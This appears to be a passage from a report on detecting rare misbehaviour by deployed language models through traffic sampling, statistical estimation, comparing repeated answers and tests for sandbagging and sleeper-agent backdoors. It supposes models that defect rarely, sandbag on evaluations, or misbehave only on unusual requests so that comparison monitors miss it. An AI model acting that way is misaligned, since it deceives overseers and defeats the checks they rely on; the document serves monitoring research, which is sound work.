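If a team samples requests as they arrive, the share of bad answers in the sample directly estimates the share in the traffic. A sample of distinct requests needs reweighting, with each result counted as many times as its request occurred. Suppose the service gives about 1,080 bad answers, 1,000 of them to one popular request. A random sample of distinct requests will probably miss that request and produce an estimate of about 80. If the sample includes it, the team counts 1,000 bad answers and multiplies by 27, because it read only one in 27 distinct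 requests, and the estimate is about 27,000. The estimates are right on average over many audits, but any single one is far from 1,080.

Reading one answer to each popular request avoids this problem if content determines the behaviour. From 200 answers, the team would learn whether the model misbehaves on any of 200,000 requests, or 20% of the traffic. If chance determines the behaviour, the popular requests would produce about 20 bad answers on average, and reading 200 clean ones would barely change that expectation. The chance of finding a bad answer among the 200 is 2% in both cases.

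A team that doesn't know the pattern is probably better off sampling requests as they arrive. In this example, the team loses at most four percentage points of detection and still reads about 30 answers to each popular request.

Popularity is only one possible reason to read some requests more than others. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) chose requests by how likely they were to cause mistakes. They took templates for school mathematics problems and made about 100,000 versions of each by changing names and numbers. Failures were heavily concentrated. On one template, about 82% of the failures by a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, came from versions in which a certain fraction was 2/7.

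Kim and colleagues began with random versions, noted which details accompanied failures, and gradually chose more versions with those details. They then gave less weight to results from versions they had made more likely to be chosen. In the best case, random sampling would have needed 156 times as many answers to reach the same precision.

However, the method can't direct the search until some failures have been found, and the researchers left out combinations of model and template where failures were too rare. They also scored the majority vote of several answers, which removes many chance errors and makes failures look more dependent on the input. A team looking for deliberate misbehaviour that nobody has yet observed would have to guess which requests to favour.

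### How much later traffic has a match

After a clean audit, the team may want to know how many later requests it has in effect already checked. The unseen share is the probability that the next request matches none in the inspected sample. A simple estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

number of requests that occur exactly once in the sample / sample size.

This works because a request taken out of the sample has no match among the rest exactly when it occurred only once. The share of such requests therefore shows how often a new request would have no match in a sample one request smaller.

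In the example, about 24,000 of the 30,000 sampled requests occur only once in the sample, so the estimated unseen share is 80%. The true share is also 80%, since 776,000 of the 970,000 requests outside the audit have no match in it. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) bounds the estimate's worst-case mean squared error at about 0.62 divided by the sample size. For 30,000 requests, this is a typical error of less than half a percentage point.

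A larger audit would not reduce the 80% in the example, because that share of the traffic never repeats. In real traffic, moderately rare requests would eventually recur, so the unseen share would fall slowly as the audit grew.

Chatbot Arena records suggest that a real unseen share could be higher than 80%. They contain about 40,000 prompts a month, and 7.3% of the December prompts reappeared word for word in January. A team that had read every January prompt would therefore have found no exact match for about 93% of the December prompts.

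The unseen share also depends on what counts as a match. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies the same kind of reasoning to data from wearable motion sensors. Dividing 14 activities more finely, by sensor tilt and movement intensity, raised the number of distinct states in the same data to 78 and left more of the data in states with few examples. Similarly, an audit seems to cover more when it compares only first messages than when it compares full requests, but this is misleading if the model's behaviour depends on the rest of the request.

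Pal and colleagues also measure the share of the data in states that occur fewer than a chosen number of times, such as five. A similar measure would be useful if a model misbehaves on only some copies of a request, because one clean answer would not rule out misbehaviour on the other copies.

Software testers use the unseen share to estimate how much risk remains after testing. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme compares testing a program to discovering species, where each new kind of behaviour is a species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no test has exposed an error, the chance that the next test will expose one is at most the chance that it will reveal a new kind of behaviour. For the audit of 30,000 requests, this limit is 80%, so it adds nothing to the rule of three's much lower limit of one in 10,000.

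The unseen share is more useful for judging how much the smaller limit depends on the sample being representative. If the input determines whether the model misbehaves, a later request that matches a clean one in the sample is also safe. The team must assume that the other 80% of requests, which are unseen, statistically resemble the sample. That assumption becomes doubtful when users take up new tasks or a new template becomes popular.

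In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) look for new kinds of failure instead of new requests. Their method gives an upper limit on the probability that the next answer contains a failure unlike any already found. The limit stays valid even if developers check it after every answer and stop testing as soon as it is low enough. Ordinary limits assume a sample size fixed in advance, so checking them repeatedly makes developers more likely to stop too early.

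This is an improvement for teams that keep finding and fixing different failures, but it can't make a clean audit more informative, because no valid 95% limit can be much lower than the one from the rule of three.

### Why a similar request is weaker evidence

Small changes in wording can have large effects on a model's answers, so it is risky to count near-duplicates as matches in order to cover more of the later traffic. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to make them more effective. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude.

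For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B had an estimated probability of about one in eight million, compared with 28% for one of its paraphrases. This was the worst of the 25, so a typical paraphrase would make less difference, and the study used small open models. Still, an embedding test could easily treat the two requests as the same.

Templates have the same problem. If a team had tested many versions of the blue-ball mathematics template but none with the fraction 2/7, it would have missed most of gpt-oss-20b's failures.

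Auditing similar requests can support a conclusion about the whole group. If 3,000 randomly chosen versions of a template all get clean answers, the average rate of misbehaviour across versions is below about one in 1,000. A particular version could still trigger misbehaviour, unless the audit included an exact match and the request's content determines the behaviour.

Even if two requests match exactly, a harmless answer to one proves little about the answer to the other when the model samples randomly. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. When the model always chose its most probable token, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it sampled randomly and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

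### Testing software by expected use

Software engineers had to choose between testing typical use and testing varied content long before there were chatbots. In the early 1990s, John Musa, a software reliability specialist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, promoted testing based on an operational profile, which lists the operations users carry out and the probability of each. If 60% of the calls to a telephone exchange are local, about 60% of the tests are local calls. The failure rate in testing then estimates the failure rate in use, provided the profile is accurate.

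Sampling requests as they arrive follows the same principle, and so does deployment simulation. Li and colleagues note that much software testing instead aims to cover all possible inputs and outputs evenly. That is a good way to find bugs, but it doesn't show how often users will encounter them.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that operational testing becomes impractical when failures must be extremely rare, as in software on which lives depend. Suppose an aircraft's control system may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand systems in parallel would still take more than 300 years.

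An AI company can generate answers much faster than an aircraft can accumulate flying hours, but it must also judge each answer. The test's result applies only to the profile used, however long the test runs.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast rare failures before any appear. It relies on each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query leads to the behaviour in question. The method has four main steps:

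1. Researchers sample a fairly small number of queries, such as 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability of each.
2. They take the ten highest probabilities and convert each probability p_i to a score, −log(−log p_i), which rises as the probability rises.
3. They fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least that high.
4. They extend the line to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

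If the top 1% and top 0.1% of queries lie on a line, for example, extending the line gives a prediction for the top 0.001%. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, gives a reason to expect such a line for many distributions, but not all.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on AI-written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. For most of these tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less computation than generating thousands of answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes and models, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a normal distribution.

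An error of up to a factor of ten is large for planning, but a developer can still learn from such a forecast that a risk will grow with use. The test deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the samples, so forecasts for billions of queries would require extrapolating much further than the experiments did.

The method also assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distribution changes.

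Repetition can also prevent researchers from fitting the line used in the forecast. If the riskiest query appears 30 times in the sample, the ten highest scores are all the same. Researchers could keep one copy of each query and record how often it occurred, but the forecast would then have to factor in those counts.

### Estimating from a less safe model

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri estimate the rate of a rare behaviour by studying a related model in which it is common. They use a small open model, Qwen 3 4B, and a version of it altered to no longer refuse harmful requests.

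Pernice and Aranguri blended the original and altered models' scores for each possible next token in different proportions. Blends closer to the altered model complied with harmful requests often enough that the rate could be measured from few answers. As the original model's share increased, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line. They extended this line to the original model alone to estimate its compliance rate.

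The claim of 30 times fewer answers comes from a specific test. The researchers chose harmful prompts that the original model had never complied with in 100 tries. They then tested how well each method could distinguish prompts that got at least one harmful answer in 100,000 tries from prompts that got none. Their method did as well as ordinary sampling that used up to 30 times as many answers. This shows that the method is good at ranking prompts by risk, but not that it needs 30 times fewer answers to estimate each prompt's rate precisely.

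Other methods use importance sampling, in which researchers draw answers from a distribution where the behaviour is more common and then correct for the difference. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, adjusted the model's weights instead. Their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for some events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion. These events, such as the appearance of particular tokens, had independently estimated probabilities, and the models were small.

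These methods estimate the risk of one prompt at a time. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) vary the prompts instead, and need as few as 200 tests to estimate the probability of extremely long answers. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, so the results can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often users would encounter the behaviour.

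### Would these methods work for deliberate misbehaviour?

The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues requires elicitation probability to rise gradually from ordinary queries to the riskiest ones. If misbehaviour is purely input-determined, an affected query has a probability of one and every other query has zero, so a sample without an affected query gives no warning. There is also no rise under per-request chance, because every query has the same small probability. The method would suit an intermediate pattern, in which some requests are more likely than others to trigger misbehaviour.

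Pernice and Aranguri's method needs a related model that misbehaves often and in the same way as the original. For harmful requests, removing the original model's refusals produces such a model. There is no obvious equivalent for a rare defection strategy, because a model that refuses less doesn't necessarily defect more. A developer could train a model to misbehave deliberately, but couldn't be sure that it would do so on the same requests as the original.

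Angell and colleagues need examples of the behaviour to build their altered model. Yang and colleagues don't, but they need a score that rises as an answer gets closer to the behaviour. Designing that score is possible for a known action, such as deleting a database, but much harder for misbehaviour nobody has thought of.

Methods that study a single prompt could help if the model misbehaves at random with the same probability on every request, because any prompt would reveal the rate. If the input determines whether the model misbehaves, auditors using these methods would probably examine unaffected prompts and correctly find nothing wrong with them.

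*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argues for a more ambitious approach, which is to calculate the probability of catastrophic behaviour without having to find an input that causes it. If it worked, this would suit input-determined misbehaviour better than any of the sampling methods. In an early test, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated how often random inputs would lead small models to produce a particular token. The models always chose their most probable token, so the input alone determined the result. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, gave better estimates than the methods that did not search.

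## Comparing answers to the same request

A reviewer who reads one answer at a time can easily miss a bad answer that sounds plausible. When a request repeats, the reviewer can also compare the answers. Suppose 1,000 customers ask a shop's AI assistant how long they have to return a parcel. If 999 answers give 30 days and one gives three, the odd answer stands out even to someone who doesn't know the shop's policy.

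A monitor could make this comparison in four steps:

1. Group the answers by identical request, perhaps ignoring details such as the date in the system prompt.
2. Describe the usual answer in each group. Some requests will have several usual answers.
3. Flag any answer that departs from the usual one in substance, such as a different figure, an unexpected refusal or a link that no other answer contains. A change of wording alone doesn't count.
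4. Have a person or another AI model review the flagged answers.

A flag shows only that an answer is unusual, not that the model misbehaved on purpose. The groups of answers also need to be fairly large, because if a request occurs twice and the answers disagree, the comparison can't show which one is unusual.

### How many flags would be real

In the million-request example, 200 popular requests account for 200,000 answers. Under per-request chance, these include about 20 of the expected 100 bad answers. The other 80 are answers to requests that occur once, so there is nothing to compare them with.

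Suppose ordinary variation triggers one flag per 1,000 answers. The 200,000 answers in the repeated groups then produce about 200 false alarms. If the monitor also flags all 20 bad answers, there are about 220 flags, and one in 11 is correct. If it flags only half of the bad answers, about one in 21 is correct.

A reviewer would still save a great deal of work. Among 220 answers picked at random from all the traffic, there is only a 2% chance of finding even one bad answer, while the 220 flagged answers would contain up to 20. But the benefit depends heavily on the rate of false alarms:

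| False alarms per 1,000 answers | False alarms in 200,000 answers | Largest possible share of real flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 | 200 | 1 in 11 |
| 4 | 800 | 1 in 41 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 1 in 81 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 1 in 501 |

The false alarm rate is probably higher than one per 1,000 answers. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two open models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, with each model always picking its most probable token. The wording of the answer changed with the load on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 for Llama-3.1-70B. The final answer changed on 33 problems for Qwen and 16 for Llama.

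Each of those 33 problems has at least one odd answer out of three, so at least 33 of the 3,957 answers are odd, or about eight per 1,000. The figure for Llama is about four per 1,000. Random sampling, which most chat services use, would normally raise these rates.

### How much answers vary from one run to the next

Answers to open-ended questions vary far more than answers to mathematics problems. For *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 questions that called for a list to the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026. They sent each question to each service 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States. Two answers from the same service to the same question listed different items first 32% of the time.

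The amount of variation depended mostly on the individual question. In 315 of the 1,200 combinations of question, service and country, every answer had the same first item. Objective questions had more stable answers than subjective ones, but the topic made little difference. A monitor would therefore do better to measure the normal variation in each group than to apply one tolerance to all.

Identifying the most common item takes a fair number of copies of the request. When one item led the next by at least 40 percentage points, eight answers were almost always enough to identify the leader. When the gap was ten points or less, eight answers were enough about half the time, and 25 answers only 60% of the time. In such close cases, a monitor should treat both items as normal.

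Even refusals can be ordinary variation. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues analysed 59,347 responses to harmless questions and found 168 refusals, almost three per 1,000, and 592 requests for clarification.

Some recent models are very consistent on simple decisions. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) repeatedly offered models a choice between a sure payment and a 50% chance of 20 tokens in a game. They estimated the sure payment that each model treated as equal to the gamble. Across repeated runs, the standard deviation of this estimate was 0.31 tokens for Claude Opus 5, but less than 0.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

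Answers still differ on harder tasks. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems of one type in every run, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them in all three of its runs. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 flawed problems in three runs. Answers that presented an impossible problem as solved were too common here to be a sign of a rare strategy, although such an answer might look like a lie.

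A monitor may compare today's answers with last month's, so it also matters how much answers change over time. Żatuchin (2026), in *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers*, asked Gemini 3.1 Pro the same 54 questions about business software over 52 days and recorded whether each answer named certain brands. When a brand appeared in all three answers to a question, or in none, the same was true in the next round 94.5% to 97.5% of the time. No brand went from always to never appearing, or the reverse. This is encouraging, but whether an answer names a brand is a much simpler feature than its full content.

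Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, found less stability. They gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. Daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance in its average score and moved that score by up to 14% of the full scale. They suggest that providers may use methods that need less computation when their servers are busy. The result comes from one model and one problem, but it is a reason to compare answers from similar times of day where possible.

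### Why servers give different answers at temperature zero

Larsen attributed changes in answers at temperature zero partly to rounding in graphics processors. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the rounding changes from one request to the next:

1. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.
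2. A server processes several requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects the order in which the graphics processor adds numbers.
3. The tiny differences in the totals slightly change the tokens' probabilities. If two tokens are almost tied, the other one may now come out ahead.
4. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the answer can then be quite different.

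The answer to one person's request can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A monitor that compared only the text might flag those eight, even though both descriptions are correct.

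The remedy is to make the processor add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. An early version of the change took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. The deterministic modes that Xin and colleagues tested in two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their own system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long.

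Like batch size, prefix caching can change the rounding, because a server may do the sums in a different order when it reuses stored results. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this with agent tasks, sending one request at a time. Without caching, every token repeated exactly. For one small model, switching between cached and recomputed text changed 37.4% of the tasks' outputs, rising to 82.5% when the model's weights were stored in a compressed four-bit format.

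Deterministic modes can miss some of these causes. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that the built-in modes of vLLM and SGLang often passed every test with a Llama model, but all of them failed some tests with a Gemma model. The researchers' own system, which they partly verified with mathematical proofs, gave matching results in all 5,488 comparisons.

Removing this noise would reduce false alarms, but at temperature zero it would also remove the differences between answers that a monitor is meant to detect. If a fully deterministic server always picks the most probable token, exact duplicates always get the same answer, and any misbehaviour depends only on the input. Removing the noise would therefore help monitoring mainly where the service still samples at random.

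A record of token probabilities could help a reviewer decide what caused a flag. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical noise from rounding significantly affects probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but has a negligible effect on those close to 0 or 1. If the model was almost certain of its usual choice but gave a different answer, rounding is an unlikely explanation, though random sampling could still have produced the difference.

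### When every copy gets the same bad answer

If the input alone determines whether the model misbehaves, no answer in the group will differ from the rest. All 1,000 customers would read that they have three days to return a parcel, and the monitor would record "three days" as the usual answer.

Honest mistakes can be just as consistent. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of questions that are easy for people, about half of the shortfall in reliability came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest came from questions that it got wrong in only some runs. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* reviews research in medicine and education that likewise found only a weak link between consistency and correctness.

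To find a consistently bad answer, a monitor needs a comparison from outside the group:

- **Near-duplicates.** Customers who worded the question differently may have received the correct answer of 30 days. However, Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording can change the chance of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude, so a difference could have an innocent cause. The results for recent models are more promising. Across the most stable 80% of rewordings, the choices that Mikaelson and colleagues measured hardly moved for three of the four models, though they shifted by about 0.9 tokens for Claude Opus 5.
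- **Earlier versions of the model.** A new answer to an old question deserves attention, but developers release new versions partly to change the answers. If the earlier version misbehaved in the same way, the comparison shows nothing.
- **Other models.** These are less likely to share the same fault, but they disagree for many ordinary reasons. When Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first every time, while Perplexity never listed it.

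Comparisons between models can also mislead detector developers. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors that used embeddings to identify deceptive answers. The detectors caught 89% of deceptive answers when the honest and deceptive answers came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when all the answers came from the same model, because they had learned to recognise which model wrote an answer instead of whether it was deceptive.

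An audit that reads one answer to each popular request could also find the problem.

### Reproducing a suspected case

Input-determined misbehaviour is hard to spot by comparing copies, but easy to confirm once someone reports it. If each of the 1,000 customers has a one-in-200 chance of complaining, there is a 99% chance that at least one will. The operator can then reproduce the bad answer, as long as they resend the whole request to the same version of the model.

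If a model misbehaves at random, independently each time it receives a request, rerunning a request that led to misbehaviour will almost always give a good answer. At a rate of one in 10,000, 100 reruns have about a 1% chance of reproducing the misbehaviour.

A hundred clean reruns show that this exact request doesn't always trigger misbehaviour, but they are only weak evidence against random misbehaviour at a low rate. They also don't distinguish a deliberate act from a rare mistake, since neither would usually recur. Failing to reproduce the misbehaviour is therefore no reason to dismiss the report.

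Between these extremes, reruns are very useful. If a request leads to misbehaviour 10% of the time, 30 reruns have a 96% chance of reproducing it at least once. About 100 of the 1,000 original answers would also be bad, so the monitor would find a cluster of similar departures rather than a single odd answer.

A different kind of rerun repeats the original random draws. If the service recorded the random seed and originally ran deterministically, it can regenerate the same answer token by token. Xin and colleagues did this with 512 randomly sampled answers for each of three models, and every one matched exactly. A match is good evidence that the model wrote the disputed answer and that nobody altered the log afterwards. It doesn't show how often the model would write such an answer, because every rerun with the same seed repeats the same draws.

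Few services could serve models deterministically at the start of 2026. *LLM-42* (2026) describes the practice as largely confined to debugging and verification at that time, and offers a way to apply it only to the requests that need it.

### Semantic entropy

Researchers already use repeated answers to look for factual errors. One common measure, semantic entropy, relies on the idea that a model that hasn't learned a fact will tend to give different answers each time. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes how the method groups answers by meaning. A language model checks whether each new answer and an example from an existing group imply each other. If they do, the answer joins that group. An answer that matches no existing group starts a new one.

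The entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. If group i holds a share p_i of the answers, the entropy in bits is

−Σ p_i log₂ p_i.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model that names the capital of Canada as Toronto twice, Montreal once and Vancouver once. The shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the entropy of the answers is 1.5 bits. Four identical answers would have an entropy of zero, even if they were all wrong.

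*BEACON* (2026) reports a score of 0.595 for semantic entropy alone. This score is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen faulty answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing would score 0.5. Combining semantic entropy with 30 other measures raised the score to 0.825.

Entropy is a poor signal of rare misbehaviour. If 999 answers have the same meaning and one differs, the entropy is only about 0.011 bits, far below that of many harmless open-ended questions. Grouping the answers by meaning is more useful, because a monitor could look directly for very small groups. No published trial seems to have applied semantic entropy to deliberate misbehaviour at such low rates.

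### Tests for a changed model

Customers who use a model through a provider's API (an interface for other software) can't easily tell whether the provider has replaced or altered it. Several statistical tests are meant to detect such changes from the model's answers to fixed requests.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 API services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each check was a request for one token and its probability, so the test was cheap. The researchers reported a change only when the difference between successive days was far outside that service's normal range. They concluded that undisclosed changes were widespread.

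Some services don't reveal token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) detects changes in a model using only the returned tokens. Its method finds requests whose answers are extremely sensitive to small changes in the model, then sends them repeatedly. It was as accurate as methods that use probabilities, and cost one thirtieth as much as the next best token-only method.

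These tests could show that a monitor's record of usual answers is out of date. They are much less suited to finding the misbehaviour itself, because they detect changes in the model's overall pattern of answers.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) comes closer because it covers a dishonest provider that uses a different model for only some requests. The test compares the API's answers with many answers from a trusted copy of the advertised model. Statistically, this occasional substitution resembles a model that occasionally misbehaves, although here the provider acts deliberately, not the model.

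Any such test would fail if substitutions were rare enough. If the provider substituted another model at random on one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 requests would probably contain no substitutions. All the answers would then come from the advertised model, so no analysis of them could reveal that the provider sometimes substitutes another.

### Comparing answers to related requests

Software testers often don't know the correct output for an input, but they may know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. For example, if every road is two-way, a route planner should normally find the same distance between two towns in either direction. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes an input in a chosen way, runs the program on both versions and checks whether the outputs have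 the expected relationship.

Comparing answers to differently worded versions of a request could reveal misbehaviour determined by the input, if it affects one version but not another. However, a small change of wording can legitimately change the answer. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) collected from earlier research 191 relationships expected to hold between answers to related inputs, and tested 36 of them on three models using 561,297 groups of such inputs. False alarms remained a major problem because language is ambiguous.

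Researchers have tried comparing answers to related inputs to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can on a test of its abilities. *Same Question, Different Lies* asks each question in several ways and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. The answers should vary more when a model fails deliberately, because it has to choose how to fail on each version, whereas a model that lacks the ability should fail in much the same way each time. The method worked on models that the researchers had instructed or trained to underperform, including in cases where other methods failed.

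Lin and colleagues also tested this approach and found that it caught 67% of sandbagging with a false-positive rate of 5%. That could be useful in a test where sandbagging is common, but not for screening traffic. At these rates, a monitor screening a million requests with 100 sandbagged answers would catch 67 of them and raise about 50,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 750 would be correct.

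*Playing Dumb* compares formal biosecurity questions, which look like part of a test, with casual versions of the same questions. When system prompts told models to underperform, their accuracy on the two versions differed by more than 50%. Such a large gap is easy to find because the underperformance affected many questions.

Another test involved a backdoor, which is hidden training that makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in the request. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compared a backdoored model's answers with a record of safe behaviour and also asked it questions with known answers. The method had an accuracy of 92.5% with no false positives. Showing that its false-positive rate is below one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 harmless answers without a false positive.

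In all of these experiments, researchers caused the misbehaviour, and it was far more frequent than one in 10,000. The experiments show that comparing answers can expose some deliberate behaviour, but not that it would find a rare case in ordinary traffic.

### If misbehaviour falls only on unusual requests

A model might misbehave only on unusual requests. In the million-request example, all 100 bad answers could then be answers to the 800,000 requests that occur only once. Comparing answers to identical requests would find none of them, however few false alarms it raised.

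This would require the model to distinguish common requests from unusual ones, but a single conversation rarely shows how often other people have sent the same request. A long, detailed request might be unique, or a program might send it every night.

General knowledge still gives some indication of how common a request is. A greeting is obviously common, while a letter full of one family's private details is almost certainly not. The objection is therefore weaker than it first appears, but it can't be ruled out. A low rate of misbehaviour on repeated requests is only limited evidence about the rest of the traffic, so a monitor would still need to inspect a random sample of requests that occur once.

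## Using repetition in a live monitoring system

In a live service, requests from many users and programs arrive mixed together. Before anyone can compare answers, software has to determine which requests match and which differences to ignore.

### What the service would have to build

For each request, the monitor would need to do four things:

1. Record the request, along with the model version and settings such as the temperature.
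2. Remove fields that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a tracking number, and compute a fingerprint of what remains.
3. Look up the fingerprint in a store of past answers.
4. Compare the new answer with the stored ones, send it to a reviewer if it stands out, and add it to the store.

The fingerprint would normally be a hash, like the codes in Alibaba's traffic records, but calculated from everything that remains of the request. Changing a single character gives a completely different hash. A common type of hash takes 32 bytes however long the request is, so a billion of them would fit in 32 gigabytes. The chance that two different requests share a hash by accident is negligible.

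A hash finds only exact matches. To catch more repeats, the service could first convert each request to a standard form, for example by lowercasing it and removing extra spaces. *GPTCache* (Fu and Feng, 2023) suggests going further and reducing both "tell me a joke" and "I want to get a joke" to one string. This makes the groups larger, but answers within a group may then differ because the requests were worded differently.

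The store doesn't have to keep every answer in full. If a program asks for a one-word decision, the monitor can keep a count, such as 412 acceptances and one refusal. For longer answers, it could keep their figures and links. The reviewer would still need the full text of any flagged answer, so the service would have to keep recent answers in full for at least a short time.

### Choosing which fields to ignore

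Suppose an online shop's program asks a model whether to accept a return. Each request contains the same instructions, which allow 30 days for returns in Germany and 14 in France, followed by the details of one case:

| Request | Time sent | Country | Days since delivery | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 09:14:07 | Germany | 20 | Accept |
| B | 09:31:52 | Germany | 20 | Accept |
| C | 09:40:15 | France | 20 | Refuse |

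If the fingerprint includes every field, none of the requests match, because each has a different time. If the monitor ignores the time, A and B match, and it can compare their answers. If it also ignores the country, C joins the group, and the model's correct refusal of C looks suspicious because it differs from the usual answer.

The monitor can ignore the time here only because the program has already calculated the number of days since delivery. If the program sent the delivery date instead, the model would need the current date to decide, and two requests that differed only in the current date could have different correct answers. So the monitor can't use the same list of ignorable fields for every customer. The people who wrote the program can best choose the fields, and they can test a choice by changing one field many times and checking that the answers stay the same.

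GPTCache, an answer-caching program, can remove much more, stripping out the instructions and keeping only the last part of a long text or the last turn of a conversation. Fu and Feng explain that otherwise a long shared prompt can make almost any two requests look alike when the software compares their embeddings. But removing the instructions would be a poor choice for a monitor, because they may explain why two answers differ.

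Even with this preparation, GPTCache made wrong matches in 39 of 876 cases in one test and 21 of 570 in another, about 4% in both. The tests are small, date from 2023 and come from the company that makes the program. But if 4% of the 200,000 repeated answers in the million-request example were wrongly matched, and each wrong match caused a false alarm, the system would raise 8,000 false alarms for at most about 20 bad answers. An exact fingerprint with few ignored fields finds fewer repeats but avoids most wrong matches.

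### What answer caching changes

A service that caches whole answers may give one generated answer to everyone who sends the same request. Suppose 1,000 people send the same request, and each newly generated answer has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being bad. The table compares no caching with two kinds of caching, one of which replaces the stored answer after every 100 requests.

| | No caching | New answer every 100 requests | One answer for everyone |
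|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the model generates | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Average number of people who get a bad answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that anyone gets a bad answer | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| People affected if it happens | Almost always 1 | Almost always 100 | 1,000 |
| Answers available for comparison | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |

If a model misbehaves by chance on each request, caching one answer for 1,000 people who send the same request doesn't change the average number who get a bad answer, but it means that either all of them get one or none do. If the content of the request determines whether the model misbehaves, this is already true without caching, so caching makes no difference to how many people are affected.

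With caching, one check of the stored answer can protect everyone who receives it. If a reviewer reads the answer before the service gives it out, and recognises 90% of bad answers, the average number of people affected falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Without caching, the reviewer would have to read all 1,000 answers to achieve the same reduction.

When a system caches an answer and reuses it for repeated requests, the monitor loses samples it could have compared. One compromise is to generate five answers when a request first becomes popular, compare them and store one that agrees with the rest. This still takes far less computation than answering every request afresh. The comparison would expose a single odd answer, but if the request itself triggers misbehaviour, all five answers would be bad and the comparison would miss it.

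Caching also changes how an operator should investigate a complaint. If the model misbehaves at random, with a small chance on each request, sending the request to the model again will almost certainly produce a good answer, even if the service has given the same bad one to hundreds of people. The operator should check the stored answer first, and can protect later users by deleting it.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

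In August and September 2025, three technical faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of intermittent failure in a large service.

| Fault | What happened | Models affected | Time from start to first fix |
|---|---|---|---|
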